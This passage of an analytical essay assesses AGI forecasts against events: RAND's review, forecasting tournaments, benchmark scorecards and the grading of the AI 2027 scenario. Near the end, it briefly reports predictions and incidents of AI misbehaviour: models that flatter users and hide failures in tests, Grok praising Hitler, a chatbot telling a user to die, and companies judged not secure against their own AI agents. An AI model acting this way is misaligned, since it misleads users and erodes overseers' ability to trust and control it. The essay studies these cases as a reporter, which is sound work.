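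Tests with neatly defined tasks may also overstate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than such tests suggest. A government using this trigger would have to decide in advance whether it applied to test tasks or real projects.

The review is also inconsistent about how firm triggers should be. Its summary calls for concrete ones, but its chapter on strategy warns against "trip wires" that would set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other striking milestones, none of which led to a dramatic change in policy on its own. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should use such indicators to guide continuing assessment. Officials could then interpret new evidence, but they could also reassess and do nothing.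 Karnofsky's if-then commitments are stronger in this respect because they specify the response beforehand.

### Weak tests, dependence and forecasts that change events

One of the review's main criticisms of AGI forecasting is that progress is hard to measure. Tests meant to last for years quickly become too easy. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, after which the leading models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. Models may also have seen the answers in training. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time.

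Sarma and colleagues had trouble keeping their own review up to date. In one chapter they report that a Google model had scored about 85% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026, but in a table in the next chapter they describe leading models as well below expert level on it.

Forecasters also lack resolved forecasts of AGI to learn from and depend on AI companies for information. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics test that the Forecasting Research Institute used in its forecasts, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score. Investment is also hard to interpret, because the companies that spend the most on AI often make the boldest forecasts about it.

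Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Their own review falls somewhat short of this, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of it. Sarma and colleagues saw no consistent bias in the models' errors but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. They also cite an "independent European policy assessment", but RAND Europe (2025) originally published that paper, by Negele and colleagues, so it only weakly confirms RAND's conclusions.

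Even an independent forecast can change what it predicts. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips, but chipmakers then planned around it to avoid falling behind. Forecasts of early AGI may similarly attract money and talent that bring it sooner, while forecasts of late AGI may make people complacent.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress could also turn out wrong because companies believe them and slow down. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic expects its automation figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down.

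Publishing the evidence behind a forecast may affect events too. Anthropic removed key parts of METR's report before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the question that Sarma and colleagues consider most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

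### Whether preparation matters more than the date

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures, not when AGI will arrive. But they warn that if AGI comes within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. Research programmes, specialist training and new systems of support for workers take years to build.

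RAND's exercises suggest that the date matters to decision-makers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during a national crisis linked to advanced AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

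A rough date is often enough, however. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One takes five years to build and then removes half of a risk, while the other takes one year and removes a tenth. If AGI is almost certainly more than a year away, the slower programme removes more risk on average if the chance that AGI takes more than five years is above 20%. A planner who puts that chance at 40% should make the same choice as one who puts it at 95%. Only someone confident that AGI will come very soon should choose differently.

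If the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, there is probably time for most of RAND's programmes. Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. If he is right, governments should concentrate on what they can do in months, such as emergency plans and better monitoring inside AI companies.

Sarma and colleagues regard the possibility of a very short timeline as a reason for urgency. But urgency helps only with preparations that can be ready before AGI arrives. To have time for the others, governments would have to delay AGI, and the review does not include slowing AI among its policies.

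## How the forecasts have fared so far

Nobody can yet say whether a forecast of AGI in 2030 or 2050 is right. But many of these forecasters also predicted test scores, company revenues and political events for 2025 and 2026, and researchers have begun to check those predictions. Most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Researchers have checked far fewer forecasts about regulation, accidents and alignment, and those erred in both directions.

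### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

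The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields and found almost no difference in overall accuracy. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. The experts did better on AI, but both groups were too cautious. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to what happened.

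| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The ratio between the two columns measures how strongly each result favours the experts. For the Olympiad, it is nearly four to one. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to one. But better language models explain all four results, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

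The experts' advantage on AI may also reflect optimism more than insight. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology too, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off.

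Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

### Who underestimated AI, and by how much

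Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, checked more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared 18 months of events with predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He checked whether outcomes fell inside the ranges he had given in his own forecasts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, but mostly compared other people's central estimates with the results.

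| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
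| Share of work tasks that people do with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The same proportional error could add years to a longer forecast. If it applied to Amodei's prediction that AI would match Nobel laureates within one or two years, the wait could be from one to six years.

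AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score is doubling at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, but he had tended to expect a score of 10% to rise only to about 12% in that time.

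Todd chose which forecasts to score, and his conclusion supports his own argument from March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He does report his own misses, and he notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth so far. Predictions that expected progress too soon are also easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.

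A survey by the AI Digest is a fairer test, because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the forecasts of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (forecast 40%, result 40.7%) and on a test of machine-learning research. They were too low on cybersecurity tasks (62%, 82%) and computer use (60%, 72.6%), but too high on fixing real software bugs (88%, 80.9%). People who already expected rapid progress therefore did not consistently underestimate test scores. They did badly underestimate the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion against a forecast of $16 billion.

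Forecasters may have overestimated the pace of AI progress in earlier years. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that they did. Anyone who now moves every forecast earlier to correct for the errors of 2025 and 2026 is assuming that progress will keep outpacing forecasts.

### The expert panel's forecasts against events

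Few of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts have reached their target dates, but several are already outdated. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but according to Todd's figures, it passed that level by September 2026.

The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in November mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI. The experts had correctly rated success more likely than not, but they misjudged the timing. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over fifteen years means about 6% a year, and the first solution came little more than a year after the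 panel began.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Naam puts the same model at about four hours, which would already exceed all three medians.

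Newer models are probably well past 3.4 hours. According to Naam, the time horizon at 80% success has doubled with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Going from 3.1 to 3.4 hours would take less than one point, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading score is rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, models would have passed the expert median less than three weeks after METR's result. But this is an extrapolation, and METR's tests were already close to their limit in May. If METR cannot measure longer tasks before the end of the year, the panel's forecast may look accurate only because the tests could not register a longer time horizon.

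Small differences between these figures mean little. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) concludes that the choice of tasks has a very large effect on the results and that the margins of error are very wide. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data would often raise the estimates at 80% success and lower those at 50%.

A correct forecast of the test result could still mislead people about useful work. Naam reports that in actual research tasks, AI succeeds 80% of the time on work lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that the newest models' estimated horizons are more than 30 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

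### AI 2027's early predictions

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, twice. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, across the measurable predictions, real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on time.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of a set of real software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
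| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its domestic rivals | 0–2 months |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

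The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. It averaged by category because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. On time horizons, progress was at 104% of the speed implied by the group's model, but only 66% of the speed shown in its published graph, which contained an error.

In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping some older predictions from the list, including those about test scores in mid-2025, which had been too optimistic. The score for AI's effect on research speed is also hard to interpret. A member of the group said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that it was very low mostly because the group had changed its mind about how much AI was already helping in early 2025. A lower starting point makes the scenario look further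 ahead of reality even if the rate of improvement was right.

METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which thezvi puts several months ahead of AI 2027. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If AI alone had doubled the overall pace, and algorithms account for half of that pace, as the group assumes, algorithms would be advancing three times as fast as before, which happens in the AI 2027 scenario in January 2027. But with the lowest speedup in METR's range, 1.3, algorithms would be advancing only 1.6 times as fast, which would put actual progress several months behind the scenario.

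The estimate still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt, who co-wrote AI 2040, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR is very unsure of this share. METR also warns that its measure covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

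### How named forecasters changed their dates

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks how 15 forecasters, including FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus community, changed their predictions. Each had given at least two dates for roughly the same event, the arrival of AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

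| Period | Direction of most changes | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Earlier | Most of the group, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu |
| Early 2025 to the start of 2026 | Later | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community; only Todd moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier | Everyone who changed their forecast |

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each changed their forecasts of when AI will automate coding by roughly a year and a half. Some forecasters had made larger changes before 2023. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, and in 2022 it was 2040, according to an analysis Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

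Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, but should not be able to predict the direction of the change. Someone who expects next year's news to bring their date forward should bring it forward now. The two reversals in three years suggest that forecasters may react strongly to events of the previous few months. FutureSearch links the changes to whichever companies were in the news at the time.

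The 15 also did not reach their views independently. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote AI 2040 together, and most of the others follow the same test results and read one another. Disagreements between them can also fade without being resolved. FutureSearch (2026) reports that its forecasters studied the AI 2027 model in 2025 and concluded that superhuman coding would take longer than the authors thought, because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. The authors moved towards this view during 2025, then moved back in early 2026.

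Superforecasters may have changed their views more than experts. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for an AI system that could pass a long Turing test and three other tests was 2060, compared with 2046 for experts. In 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's panel gave 2047 as the date for AGI, and the experts gave 2050. The definitions and many of the forecasters were different, so the 13-year gap between the superforecasters' dates doesn't measure how much they changed their minds, but their date is now earlier than the experts' instead of later.

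### Forecasts of regulation, incidents and alignment

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters estimated the chance that each of OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise during 2025. OpenAI was then rating these risks on a scale from low to critical.

| Risk | Change | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| AI acting independently of people | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
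| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None; OpenAI dropped the category |

The average squared error on the three resolved questions is 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have given 0.25. The forecasters did clearly worse on these questions than on test scores, though three questions are too few to show that they had no skill. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much a language model could help a non-expert make a weapon. The questions also depended on OpenAI's own ratings, which the company could change or abolish before the questions resolved.

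Forecasters overestimated the public's reaction to AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The AI Futures Project also overestimated public attention and says this was its biggest error among the predictions it could measure, though it wonders whether it chose the wrong survey question. The error matters for regulation because several scenarios assume that public alarm will make governments act.

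Security problems, by contrast, have come sooner than AI 2027 predicted. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, found a year after the scenario's publication that most predictions about computing power and test scores had slipped, while many about safety, security and governance had come true early. Its main example is Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. The scenario had not expected this until early 2027. The tracker concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. But finding software flaws is itself a capability, so the same event could count as faster progress in capabilities. The scenario was too hopeful about how well companies would protect themselves. It assumed that by mid-2026 the leading company could keep out criminal hackers and guard against disloyal staff, but the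 AI Futures Project judged in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against its own AI agents.

*2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that a serious AI incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, would happen in 2025, and judges it probably false. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks eight major predictions from the essay and finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. The wrong one was that open models would fade away. Their survival makes control harder, because a company cannot recall a model that anyone can download.

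The few resolved forecasts about regulation also have a mixed record. The 2023 Metaculus workshop's forecasts did well on limits to computing power and badly on reporting rules. A single presidential order can settle such a question, so forecasters have no steady trend to extend, as they do for test scores.

The predictions about alignment mostly describe how models would behave. AI 2027 said that models in late 2025 would flatter their users and sometimes hide failures in tests, but that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether to count the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as an exception, since users had partly prompted the behaviour. None of these gradings tests a forecast that a particular alignment method would work or that a particular law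 would reduce harm, which are the forecasts a government would most need when choosing between methods or laws.

### What a good short-term record is worth

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that the tournament would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly been worried about extinction, or mostly unworried, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

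The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on tests than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI explains how people can agree about tests and still disagree about AGI. Lifland, of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about what high scores imply for automating real work. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, and another year of rising scores would be consistent with both his view and Lifland's.

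Short-term accuracy still helps in judging claims that depend on the near future. Forecasters who chose a late AGI date because they expected little progress in mathematics before 2030 should now reconsider it, but those who expected slow adoption have less reason to, because large effects on jobs and growth have not appeared. Two-year trends also may not continue for twenty years. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's data, saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, however, it had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

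More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, although Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought it unlikely. Their forecasts for 2050 are much further apart, at 20.5% and 46%, and a "no" in 2030 would be almost no help in choosing between them.
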